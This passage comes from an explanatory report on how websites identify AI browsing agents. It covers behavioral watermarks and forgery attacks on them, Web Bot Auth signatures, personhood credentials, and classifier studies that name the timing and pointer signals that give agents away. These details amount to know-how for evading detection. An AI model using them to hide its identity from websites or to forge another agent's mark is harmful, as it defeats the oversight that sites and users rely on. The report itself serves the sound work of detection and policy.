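An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, avoid the numbering problem by using the agent's last three actions to select the favored subset. The watermark is then a pattern in which actions tend to follow others. Deleting an action disrupts at most the four short sequences that contain it, and the detector can read the rest without knowing their positions in the log.

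SeqWM passed its detection test in all nine combinations of three small language models and three benchmarks, with scores from 2.5 to 11.4. The team that built SeqWM also tested Agent Guide, which scored between −2.2 and 1.8 and never met the paper's 1 percent standard. AgentMark failed too, but it encodes a number and normally uses a different kind of check. Because a competing team ran these tests, they may not show Agent Guide at its best. Another plausible reason for its failure is that many steps in a practical task have one obviously right action. If an agent is 98 percent sure of an action, raising the probability of every alternative by half still leaves it 97 percent sure.

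An and colleagues also explain why the z formula would be unsafe for their own scheme, SeqWM. The formula treats each choice as independent, but SeqWM favors the same subset whenever the same three actions recur. A visitor who habitually follows those actions with the same next one will score the same hit repeatedly. This makes extreme scores more common than the formula predicts, so it understates the number of false positives.

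Agent Guide's results may reflect a related problem. All of its runs used the same key, and none of the 12 unmarked runs scored below zero, although about half should have by chance. Perhaps the key happened to favor actions the agents already tended to choose.

SeqWM addresses this by scoring the same record with 1,000 wrong keys and checking whether the right key scores better. A visitor's habits affect all the scores alike, so they cancel out. But the lowest false-positive rate this test can reach is 1 in 1,001, which would still wrongly flag about a thousand people in a million. A large site would need many more wrong keys, which adds only computing time.

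### Rewording and forgery

Websites often change their wording, for example from "Add to cart" to "Buy now", or display a page in another language. Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark under this kind of change by rewording the descriptions the agent received in 134 household tasks, without changing the tasks. The agent chose the same action in only about half of the steps, and the verifier recovered the right bits in 16.8 percent of them.

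Ji, Wan and colleagues checked the code for that experiment and found that it kept AgentMark's key for each step fixed (*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, 2026). The low figure therefore reflects changes in the model's probabilities. In actual use, rewording could also change the key, because AgentMark computes it partly from the text of the situation.

Their own scheme, from October 2026, groups actions by meaning and marks the group, so a renamed action usually stays in the same group. They tested it on five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In ToolBench, after another model had reworded the tools' names and descriptions, the scheme detected 49 to 66 percent of marked records, while a version that relied on exact names detected 5 to 17 percent. In ALFWorld, the scheme detected 92 to 97 percent and the exact-name version at most 1 percent.

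Grouping makes detection less reliable. On unaltered ToolBench records, exact names gave perfect detection, while groups gave 71 to 84 percent. Groups also did worse when steps were missing. Each ToolBench record combined 20 separate tasks. The detector had a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which would wrongly flag 10,000 people in a million.

Ji and colleagues also examined forgery, which they say earlier work on agent watermarks had ignored. A forger tries to pass off other behavior as the marked agent's, to gain that agent's privileges or get its developer blamed. If the groups come from a public language model, a forger who has seen one marked record can work out which groups the key makes more likely and choose actions from them. This attack succeeded every time. When the secret key also determined the grouping, the success rate fell to about 21 percent, and a stronger version lowered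 it to 1.2 percent in the main test.

A forger can defeat that defense by collecting marked records, noting which action followed which, and building new sequences from those pairs. The detector accepted 76 to 98 percent of these forged sequences, about as many as the 88 to 98 percent it accepted from the real agent. The paper leaves this attack unsolved and describes watermarks as "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure". A website could therefore use a watermark as a clue about where traffic came from, but the watermark would be a poor reason to grant special access.

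### From the agent's log to the website's

All four schemes mark high-level choices, such as which tool to use or whether to bookmark a post, and their tests used the agents' own records from benchmarks and simulations. A website records events such as clicks and keystrokes, so it would have to reconstruct the choices from those events to read one of these watermarks.

| What a detector may need | What the website has |
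|---|---|
| The agent's choices, in order | Only choices made on that site, and only if they caused an event |
| The options at each step | The links and buttons it displayed, but not which ones suited the user's task |
| The agent's probabilities (AgentMark) | Nothing |
| The situation as the model saw it (AgentMark) | The page it sent, but not the screenshot or text that the harness made from it |
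| The secret key | Nothing, unless somebody shares it |

The missing options are a serious problem. An agent shopping for socks will ignore most of the links on a page, so a detector that counts every link as an option will get p wrong. The site also has data on only its own part of a task. An agent that compares prices across five shops may make only three or four choices at each.

A site could create more choices on purpose. Kang and colleagues built test pages to draw out differences between agents, including a quiz whose answer buttons had hidden labels that didn't match the visible text. A shop could offer several equivalent routes to the same product and record which one a visitor took. But it would need many such additions to reach 50 choices, let alone 200, and human customers would have to put up with the clutter.

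Putting the watermark in the harness might be easier. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that the signs of automated browsing come from how automation software generates events, and that a detector could do well without any feature related to the agent's reasoning. A developer could mark the event-generation layer by having the harness choose between a slightly shorter and a slightly longer delay for each keystroke. The watermark key would determine which delay to favor. A 200-character reply would supply about 200 choices, enough for a score of 5.7 at the same 70 percent rate, without changing the model's decisions.

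None of the four papers tests this. The browser's own delays would blur the signal, and an agent that pastes its reply would leave no keystrokes to read. Anyone who can edit the harness could also remove the mark easily. Keeping the mark secret would still make it harder for outsiders to find or imitate, but a site that only needs to identify agents could use a fixed public delay, which would work as well and be much simpler.

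### Who would hold the key

If only the developer has the key, every site would have to send its visitors' records to the developer for testing. Most of those visitors would be people, who have no relationship with the developer and may not want it to know how they type. The developer would also decide whether its own agent had caused the trouble.

If every site has the key, it will leak. The same key makes and checks the mark, so any site that can recognize the agent can also forge its behavior. Anyone who gets the key can also find and remove the mark.

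A trusted third party could keep the keys and answer queries. Chan and colleagues suggest such an intermediary for information about who is behind an agent, and compare it to an internet provider that identifies a customer during a criminal investigation. They leave open who should be allowed to ask and under what conditions. This seems reasonable for investigating fraud after the fact. It is less practical for routine visits, because the intermediary would receive behavioral records from a large share of the web.

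False positives also add up across developers. If 20 companies each had a key and a site tested every 50-choice session against all of them at the 2.8 threshold, it would flag about 45,000 of a million people instead of 2,300. The site could raise the threshold, but then it would need longer records.

Most of these difficulties come from using one secret both to make a signature and to check it. Chan and colleagues suggest guarding against forged IDs with digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The developer signs with a private key and publishes the other, which sites can use to check signatures but not to make them.

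## The case for identifying agents outside their behavior

Signatures of that kind already exist for web requests. The leading scheme, Web Bot Auth, puts one in the headers a browser sends with each page request. The signature does not depend on the agent's clicks or keystrokes.

A site can check a signature on the first request, but it needs dozens of an agent's choices to read a behavioral watermark. With signatures, the site also doesn't have to record how all its visitors type to find the machines. Ordinary browsers don't send such signatures, so a person who types unusually can't set off the check by accident. The agent can also click in whatever way gets the task done.

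Under another group of proposals, a visitor would prove that a real person is behind a visit, without revealing who, and could lend that proof to an agent.

### How Web Bot Auth works

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the problems with earlier ways for agents to identify themselves. Anyone can copy the name in a user-agent string. A published range of internet addresses is harder to fake, but cloud companies rent their addresses to many customers, and a dedicated range is expensive. An agent could also agree on a secret with each website, but that only works for a few partners.

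Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their document is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, so the details may still change. The scheme works as follows:

1. The developer generates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. The developer publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on the developer's own domain.
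3. Before the agent's browser requests a page, it lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover. It adds a creation time and an expiry time and signs the result with the private key.
4. The browser also sends a header called Signature-Agent, which gives the address of the key directory. The signature has to cover this header too.
5. The site fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It can save the key for later requests.

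Suppose an agent asks shop.example for its page of socks. In slightly simplified form, the signed request would contain the following:

| Part of the request | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | GET /socks | Asks for the page of socks |
| Host | shop.example | Names the site |
| User-Agent | An ordinary Chrome string | Helps the page display properly |
| Signature-Agent | agent.example | Shows where the public keys are |
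| Signature-Input: covered parts | Method, host, path, Signature-Agent | Lists what the signature protects |
| Signature-Input: created, expires | 12:00:00, 12:01:00 | Makes the signature valid for one minute |
| Signature-Input: keyid | k7Qz… | Picks out one key from the directory |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | Names the protocol |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The signature itself |

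The agent's browser and the shop each build the same short text from the covered parts of the request. The browser signs its copy, and the shop checks the signature against its own copy. If somebody changed /socks to /checkout on the way, the two texts would differ and the check would fail.

A signature protects only the parts of a request it covers. The draft lets developers cover just the name of the site and the Signature-Agent header. Anyone who got hold of such a signature could reuse it for any page on that site until it expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Unless the developer adds a digest of the contents, even the fuller signature in the example leaves out whatever the agent submits in a form, so it would not prove that the agent ordered two pairs of socks rather than twenty.

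Stolen keys are another weakness, because the draft has no way to cancel one immediately. The developer removes the key from the directory, and each site stops accepting it when the site's saved copy of the directory expires. In the draft's sample directory, that takes up to a day.

The programmer Simon Willison came across a real signed request from ChatGPT Agent in August 2025. Its signature covered the same four parts as the example and expired after an hour. The request also carried an ordinary Chrome user-agent string. An agent can therefore keep Chrome's string so that pages work and identify itself in a different header, which removes one of the difficulties in the dispute over Comet.

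### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request has a private key matching one in the directory. A site that knows chatgpt.com belongs to OpenAI can conclude that the signature came from OpenAI's systems. But Meunier and Major warn that a signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission for what it is doing. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and send valid signatures, then move to a new domain when sites block the first. The draft leaves this possible because it is meant to serve "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

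Many agents use remote browsers rented from an infrastructure company, so the signer and the operator can also be different companies. In one of the draft's examples, a user's agent signs a request and the remote browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The site can then tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent had authorized the browser to act for it.

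The signature also doesn't identify the user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes that agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. So a shopper looking for socks and a thief testing stolen card numbers could both arrive with OpenAI's signature, and a site that blocks the key turns away both. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats losing sight of the user as the central problem. One remedy is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for an account without naming it. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), this lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

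In the earlier bank example, a signature is enough to show that a customer's agent requested a transfer. The bank would still ask whether the customer wanted the transfer, because the signature doesn't show that.

### Who signs

OpenAI has gone further than the other large AI companies in signing its agents' requests. ChatGPT Agent signs every request it sends, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* also describes signed requests for a newer product, which at launch could not log in to websites or make payments. Fingerprint's *Robodex*, a directory of bots, lists OpenAI's always-on Dots agents as signed too.

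Google is more cautious. It introduced a user agent called Google-Agent in March 2026 and published instructions for checking the agent's signatures in May, according to its *Changelog*. But it signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, and *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking internet addresses as well.

Amazon offers signing to developers who rent its cloud browser for their agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presents fewer captchas as the main benefit, and developers turn signing on or off with a single setting. Cloudflare publishes a key directory for Browser Run, the remote browser it rents to customers. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12, 2026, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo,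 2026) reports, based on findings from the security company DataDome, that few of Muse's requests carried a signature by the end of that month.

Anthropic uses the name Claude-Agent for the browsers it hosts. Loosemore (2026) found in *Duet is a polite agent* that a preview of Anthropic's personal agent Duet added "claude-agent" to its user-agent string. That is a clear declaration, though any program could add the same word.

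These companies are ahead of most of the industry. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 widely used agents and found that most don't disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI.

### Agents in the user's own browser

Signing is simplest when an agent runs on its developer's servers, because the private key can stay there too. Comet, Atlas and Claude for Chrome run on the user's machine. The security company CHEQ points out that such agents use the user's internet address, cookies and logged-in session. A signature would be especially useful here because a site has little else to identify the agent by, but it is also much harder to provide.

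If the developer builds one private key into every copy of the browser, somebody will extract it, and any program could then pass as Comet. A separate key for each user would limit the damage from a theft, but it would also permanently identify that user across the web. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) prohibited keys tied to a specific person. The 2026 draft drops the prohibition and warns that such a key exposes personal information and allows tracking.

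Keeping the key on the developer's server is more workable. Before the agent requests a page, the browser sends the details to the server and gets a signature back. This adds a short delay and lets the developer see which pages the agent requests. With Comet, the added loss of privacy would be small, since Perplexity already receives the pages its Assistant works on. A harder problem is that the server can't easily tell a genuine copy of the browser from a script that imitates one. Requiring users to log in would at least let the developer cut off accounts that abuse the service.

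Perplexity could sign the Assistant's requests and still maintain that the user, not Perplexity, visits Amazon. A user-agent string identifies Chrome without making Google the visitor, and a signature could identify the Assistant in the same way. The customer's login would still identify the customer. So the developer's key seems the right one to sign with, as long as sites take the signature to mean only that this software made the request.

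Identifying an agent is also harder when it shares a browser with a person, who might fill in half of a form and leave the rest to the agent. Web Bot Auth signs requests, not clicks, so a bank would see a signature on a transfer only if the browser tracked who pressed the button. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a setup that makes this easier, in which Claude works in its own browser inside the desktop app, away from the user's tabs and logins.

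### Shopping agents

Payment companies have reason to go beyond identifying the software, because somebody has to bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. Visa-approved agents sign their requests, and a label in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers for purchases.

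Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds evidence of consent. The user signs a "mandate", which either approves a particular shopping cart or sets conditions, such as a maximum price, under which the agent may buy on its own. A mandate gives a shop much better evidence of what the customer wanted than a signed page request does. But these schemes are built around purchases, so they do little for a forum or an online survey.

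### Proving that a person is involved

For some sites, knowing how many people are visiting matters more than knowing which software they use. A ticket seller with a limit of four tickets per buyer could serve agents, as long as a buyer with a thousand agents still counted as one buyer.

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues propose a digital credential that lets someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The paper requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace the person's activity or link it across sites, even if the issuer and the sites share their records.

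In one possible design, the issuer checks a passport or meets the applicant in person. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it. When the person visits a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret without revealing the secret. The ticket seller sees the same pseudonym each time and can enforce its limit, while a forum sees a different one and can't connect the two.

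Certifying something unseen sounds impossible, but David Chaum worked out how to do it in the 1980s with what he called blind signatures. A simpler tool, the anonymous token, uses the same method. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard for such tokens, includes a version that works like this:

1. The phone picks a random number m, which will become the token, and another random number r to disguise it. The issuer's public key consists of two numbers, N and e. The phone sends the issuer m × rᵉ, keeping only the remainder after division by N, as in every later step.
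2. The issuer raises what it receives to the power d, its private key. The keys are chosen so that this turns rᵉ back into r, and the result is mᵈ × r.
3. The phone divides by r and keeps mᵈ, which is a valid signature on m.
4. The site raises mᵈ to the power e. If the result is m, the token is genuine.

This works in a small example where N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. The phone picks m = 5 and r = 2, and sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and sends that back. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The site computes 14³ = 2,744 and checks that the remainder is 5, the same as m.

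The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. Almost any other token could also have produced the 7 with a different r, so the issuer and the site can't match their records. Real keys have hundreds of digits, which keeps anyone from working out d.

Apple has used tokens of this kind since 2022 to let people skip captchas. The issuer vouches that the device is genuine and in good standing, and the site never learns which device it is. A token proves less than a personhood credential, because one person can own several devices and collect many tokens.

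### Lending the proof to an agent

The easiest way to delegate would be to give the agent some tokens. The agent could use only the tokens it had, and no site could trace them to the user. But the tokens wouldn't restrict what the agent did with them, so an agent given ten for booking a restaurant could use them to post reviews.

A person could limit the agent more precisely with a signed statement, such as "the holder of this key may book one table at this restaurant before six o'clock". The agent would present the statement along with proof that it holds the key. South, Marro and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their version extends OAuth, the system that lets people give one app limited access to their account on another, and ties the agent to an identified user. A user who wanted to stay anonymous could instead sign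 under the pseudonym from a personhood credential.

Adler and colleagues suggest that their credentials could be used for delegation, so that a site could tell that an agent acts for a real person. Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other specifications, so the two approaches could work together. The developer's signature would identify the software, and the delegated credential would show that someone is responsible for its conduct.

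A credential shows that a person is responsible for a visit, but some sites, such as online surveys, need to know that a person is present. Someone could present a personhood credential at the start of a survey and hand the rest to an agent. A one-per-person limit would stop people from taking the same survey fifty times, but not from submitting an agent's answers.

### Privacy

Web Bot Auth makes agents less anonymous by design. Meunier and Major say that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the protocol. Supporters can reply that the signature usually identifies a company. Everyone who uses ChatGPT Agent shares OpenAI's keys, so a website can learn very little about any of them from the signature alone.

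That reply fails for small agents. If a hobbyist writes an agent for personal use and signs its requests with a key on a personal domain, every site can recognize the same individual. Changing keys, which the draft suggests as a way to reduce tracking, would not help the hobbyist much, because the protocol identifies an agent by the address of its directory so that sites will still recognize it when its keys change. The hobbyist could blend in with the other users of a large company's remote browser, but would then depend on that company.

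An agent shared by many people should identify each user with a different code on each site. If it sent the same code everywhere, shops and forums could use it to combine their records on that person. With separate codes, each site could still block an abusive account.

The main worry about personhood credentials is how they are issued. The issuer has to establish that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, which may require identity documents or biometric data. The company behind World, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024. Defenders answer that a well-designed issuer never learns where people use their credentials. That protects people from the issuer, but a site can still link their visits by internet address, browser fingerprint or login. If proving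 personhood becomes easy, sites might also be tempted to demand it for things that people can now do without any proof, such as reading an article.

### Gatekeepers

Cloudflare co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, sells the firewall that checks the signatures, and rents out a remote browser that uses the protocol. It also decides which agents go on its list. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that end users generally direct, that signs through its platform, and that complies with Cloudflare's policy. An operator who wants a bot verified fills in a form in Cloudflare's dashboard and gives the address of the bot's key directory. Critics worry that a few such companies will decide which software may use the web.

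The protocol itself requires none of this. Any site can fetch an agent's keys and check its signature without consulting Cloudflare, and one of the draft's basic constraints is that the agent and site have no prior relationship. A small developer also doesn't have to buy a range of internet addresses. Companies that sell bot protection already decide which visitors to challenge, often by criteria that outsiders can't see.

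These are good replies to the charge that Web Bot Auth requires a gatekeeper, but they don't show that sites will accept small developers' agents. A valid signature from an unknown domain gives a site no reason to trust the agent, so most sites will probably rely on someone else's list of trusted agents. Such lists already seem to matter, since Amazon announced that it would register its customers' agents with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security so that customers don't have to apply to each company separately. Amazon's firewall also allows verified agents automatically, according to AWS (2025), which makes being listed even more valuable. A newcomer can therefore prove its identity almost for free but must still persuade several large companies to recognize it.

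Issuers of personhood credentials are gatekeepers too, and they can refuse people or make mistakes about them. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, so that no single government or company controls access. This weakens the limit of one credential per person. If a site accepts credentials from five independent issuers, one person may be able to appear as five. The ticket seller could probably tolerate that, but an online vote would be compromised if people could vote more than once.

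### Visitors who don't sign

Both approaches are voluntary, and a developer whose agent loses access when it signs requests has a reason to stop signing them. Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature, and say that a website can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an honest agent or somebody trying to avoid detection.

That may change as more agents sign. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits, 10,000 of them from agents. Of the agent visits, 200 are abusive, and none of those are signed.

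| Agent visits with a signature | Unsigned agent visits | Abusive share of unsigned agent visits | Abusive share of all unsigned visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2% | 0.20% |
| Half | 5,000 | 4% | 0.21% |
| Nine tenths | 1,000 | 20% | 0.22% |

When nine tenths of agent visits carry a signature, an unsigned agent deserves suspicion, but the site can't tell which unsigned visitors are agents. Of the 91,000 unsigned visitors, 90,000 are people, so the abusive share of unsigned visitors has barely changed.

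The draft allows a site to refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. An agent's browser could supply one but a person's ordinary browser could not, so the site would have to decide that a visitor was an agent before asking, or else turn away human customers.

Personhood credentials could in principle close the gap. A site could require a signature from every agent and a credential from every person, and refuse everyone else. Today that rule would shut out nearly all of the site's visitors. Even if credentials became common, it would exclude people who couldn't get or didn't want one, and the system would no longer be voluntary.

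Sites that don't want to go that far have to keep other checks. Meunier and Major expect them to keep using internet addresses and reputation systems alongside signatures. Sites can also check behavior, which exposed all seven agents in Wang and colleagues' tests. So a site that accepts signatures may still record how its unsigned visitors type and move the pointer, and most of those visitors will be people.

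## How well behavior separates agents from people, and why

Four experiments from 2026 suggest that websites can very reliably tell today's agents from people by recording how visitors type and move the pointer. In each experiment, researchers collected sessions from both groups and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. Once trained on examples of agents, the classifiers could usually identify them almost without error, at least on familiar tasks.

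The cause of the difference matters as much as the score because it determines who can change it. If agents stand out because of how their models make decisions, the companies that train the models control whether that continues, but if the cause is the harness, whoever writes or chooses it has control.

### Seven agents and 56 students

The largest of the four experiments, from May 2026, is also the source of the students' typing speeds in the visitor-badge example. The researchers built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. Seven agents used it to book a flight from San Francisco to New York, put three keyboards costing less than $50 in a cart, and post a summary of a discussion about chatbots. Each agent ran 1,000 trials. The 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

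The researchers then trained a classifier called FP-Agent to assign each session to one of eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. They trained separate versions on browser fingerprints, on behavior, and on both, and measured each version by its F1 score.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of sessions labeled as a given class that really belong to it. Recall is the share of that class's sessions that the classifier finds. The formula is

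F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1. The score is close to the lower of precision and recall, so perfect recall can't make up for poor precision. With several classes, researchers usually compute F1 for each class and take the average.

The score also depends on the mix of visitors. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of people. In a test with 50,000 agents and 50,000 people, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.99. On a website where 1,000 of 100,000 visitors are agents, the same detector catches 990 agents and flags 990 people, so its precision falls to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.66. Agents made up a large share of the sessions in all these experiments, so scores should be lower on a site with mostly human visitors.

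FP-Agent did much better with behavior than with the browser fingerprint:

| Evidence | F1 on the tasks used in training | F1 on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behavior | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The browser fingerprint did worst because it mostly describes the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had the same fingerprint on the same Mac, so the classifier labeled all three as Atlas, which had produced that fingerprint most often in the training data.

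No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but that is because the students used their own computers in the experiment. A person who runs an agent in their everyday browser may well have the same fingerprint as the agent. In that case, the site would have to tell them apart by their behavior.

### Typing, scrolling and pointing

Only some of the agents pressed individual keys to enter text. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted it. For the others, the researchers measured the gap between keys and the time each key stayed down:

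| Visitor | Average gap between keys (standard deviation) | Average time a key stayed down (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 ms (79) | 97 ms (27) |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms (0.8) | 11.3 ms (0.6) |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms (0.2) | 10.2 ms (0.9) |
| Manus | 1.4 ms (0.2) | 52.9 ms (0.5) |
| Claude for Chrome, when told to type | 0.6 ms (0.2) | 0.9 ms (0.2) |

Variation in timing separates people from agents as clearly as the averages do. Manus held each key for 53 milliseconds on average, which a fast typist might manage, but its standard deviation was only about half a millisecond, compared with 27 milliseconds for the students.

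Some plausible signs were weak evidence of whether a visitor was an agent or a person. Manus and Skyvern used the delete key about as often as the students used delete and backspace, although one might expect only people to make typing errors and correct them. Manus pressed it before filling in a field, apparently to clear it. Skyvern typed an answer, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, perhaps because it was trying out several versions from its model. The number of fields a visitor changed didn't help either, because it depended mostly on the task.

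The students scrolled smoothly, while the agents moved the page in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the target element, as agents that read the page's code do. Others, including Comet and Claude, moved down in short steps, as agents that work from screenshots do. The students generally scrolled farther and longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures.

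The simplest difference between the agents and the students was in how they moved the pointer. All seven agents produced a single mousemove event at the place they were about to click, then clicked immediately, while the students left a continuous trail. When FP-Agent used both kinds of evidence, its most useful feature was whether the visitor pasted anything, followed by how much the curvature of the pointer's path varied.

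These differences take time to show. The score based on behavior alone kept improving for about three minutes, while the score that also used the browser fingerprint leveled off after about one minute. Many real visits end sooner than that.

### Tasks the classifier had not seen

The near-perfect scores come from tasks that were also in the training data. When the researchers trained FP-Agent on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 from behavior alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight booking. The tasks required different interactions, so training on search boxes and forum replies did little to help the classifier when an agent opened a date picker.

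Confusing Comet with Atlas lowers the average F1 just as confusing Comet with a person would, so this result doesn't mean that a third of the agents passed as people. A shop that only wants to know whether a visitor is human would not care if one agent were mistaken for another.

Adding the browser fingerprint raised the scores on new tasks above 0.93. That recovery may be partly an artifact of the test, because the agents ran on the same few machines for all three tasks and the classifier could identify an agent by its computer.

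In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) tested classifiers on people as well as tasks that were not in the training data. Twelve participants, three agents and six scripted bots made 720 visits to a test shop, where they had to put Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive or wireless mice in the cart. Xu and Li trained four types of classifier on two of these tasks, using human data from eight participants, and tested them on the third task with the other four participants. They repeated this with each task as the test task.

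All four classifiers correctly labeled all 24 human test visits, and none labeled an agent or scripted bot as a person. The best one, a random forest, labeled all 600 test visits correctly. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts visits through a series of simple questions.

These results are better than FP-Agent's on new tasks, probably because the test was easier in other ways. All three errands involved shopping on one site, and the classifiers only had to distinguish among person, bot and agent, not identify which agent it was. The classifiers also had some information about the browser, such as its window size. Twenty-four visits by four people are too few to show how often such a classifier would misclassify people in general.

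### Network evidence and short visits

Behavior also did better than the technical details of an agent's connection in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. They ran each of their six agents 30 times on a route of seven test pages and had 30 people follow the same route. They also ran three traditional crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk, 30 times each. They then trained the same type of classifier on different parts of the data:

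| Evidence | Share of sessions labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| Timing of page requests | 86% |
| Encryption and connection settings | 77% |
| Request headers | 82% |
| Behavior on the page | 100% |
| All of these | 100% |

The crawlers are missing from the last two rows. They don't run the scripts on a page, so they leave no behavioral record.

Gemini's connection settings and headers were so similar to those of Claude and ChatGPT that the classifiers trained on these features labeled none of the 30 Gemini runs correctly, while the classifier trained on behavior labeled all of them correctly. Request timing worked worst for identifying people, with an F1 of 0.54, perhaps because people browse at such different speeds.

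The human participants all used a laptop belonging to the research team, so a classifier could have learned to recognize that laptop instead of people. Kang and colleagues checked for this by removing features that could reveal the computer or network. After the removal, the F1 score for identifying people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 when the classifier used connection settings, but stayed at 1 when it used behavior.

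The perfect score applies only to those seven pages, which the researchers designed to draw out differences, and it required a complete visit. After three page requests, the average F1 using all the evidence was only a little above 0.6, and most of the useful information at that stage came from headers and connection settings.

Companies that sell bot protection have to decide with less evidence, because an agent that makes one click may leave only a handful of mouse events. Akamai built a model for such short records using a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It treats mouse events like words in a sentence and learns how each relates to the others, such as a click to the movement before it, so it can work with a few events where older methods need many.

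According to Akamai, an agent typically appears at one point, moves straight to another and clicks. Its mouse events are often two to three seconds apart, which the company attributes to the agent's "thinking". The model's typical false positives are people who open a page, click one link and leave. Akamai expects to correct some of these errors by giving the model more information about timing.

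Cloudflare instead uses a system that collects behavior throughout a visit, because automated programs increasingly look legitimate in short bursts, according to its July 2026 *Introducing Precursor*. In one 24-hour period, the system made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones, Cloudflare's term for the domains it manages, according to the company's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*.

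Behavior in those visits often appeared to shift from human to agentic and back. Some shifts may have happened when people handed a half-completed form to an agent. Others may be errors, where the system classified the same visitor differently at different times. The laboratory experiments can't show which is more common, because each session was carried out entirely by a person or entirely by a machine.

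### Testing the thinking pauses

An agent has to wait for its model before each action or batch of actions, which makes Akamai's explanation of the gaps appealing. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built a detector around this idea in July 2026 and found that the detector did not need the pauses.

They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude did ten kinds of web task through Playwright. For comparison, they took human sessions from a public dataset of people solving captchas and generated artificial sessions for simple bots.

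The researchers first trained four detectors to label sessions as human or bot, using only data from people and simple bots, then tested them on Claude. A basic neural network labeled 39.1 percent of Claude's sessions human, a transformer 34.5 percent and a random forest 30 percent. The fourth detector, another method based on decision trees, correctly labeled every session a bot, but the researchers consider it brittle because it relied on coincidences such as missing scroll events.

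The classifiers stopped missing agents when the researchers added "agent" as a third class and gave them examples of it. The researchers trained each of three types of classifier on ten random samples of the data, and all 30 classifiers recognized every agent session in their tests, about 154 per test.

The researchers blame the original failure on the lack of a third class for agents, but the lack of agent examples in the training data may have mattered as much. They accept that a two-class detector would also catch agents if it were trained on examples of agents labeled as bots. A site using that detector could not treat agents differently from other bots, though, so the third class would still be useful to a shop that welcomes agents and blocks scrapers.

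To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers started with 17 behavioral measurements. They removed the least useful one at each step, as long as the classifier still caught every agent. Four of the measurements were meant to capture thinking pauses:

- how much the gaps between actions varied
- whether the gaps fell into a short group and a long group
- how tightly the actions were bunched together
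- how long the visitor waited before the first action

All four were gone after ten steps, and the classifier still identified every agent. It needed only two of the 17 measurements, the rate of mousemove events and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down. With those two, it never missed an agent or mistook a person or simple bot for one, although it sometimes confused people with simple bots. With the mousemove rate alone, it identified only 70 percent of the agent sessions.

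The other two measurements reflect the Playwright defaults described earlier, which produce few mousemove events and clicks of nearly identical duration. Neither depends on the model's reasoning before the click.

A high detection rate can be misleading. One classifier in the search used a single measurement and detected every agent, but only because it labeled every visitor an agent. Its recall was therefore perfect, but its precision was only one third.

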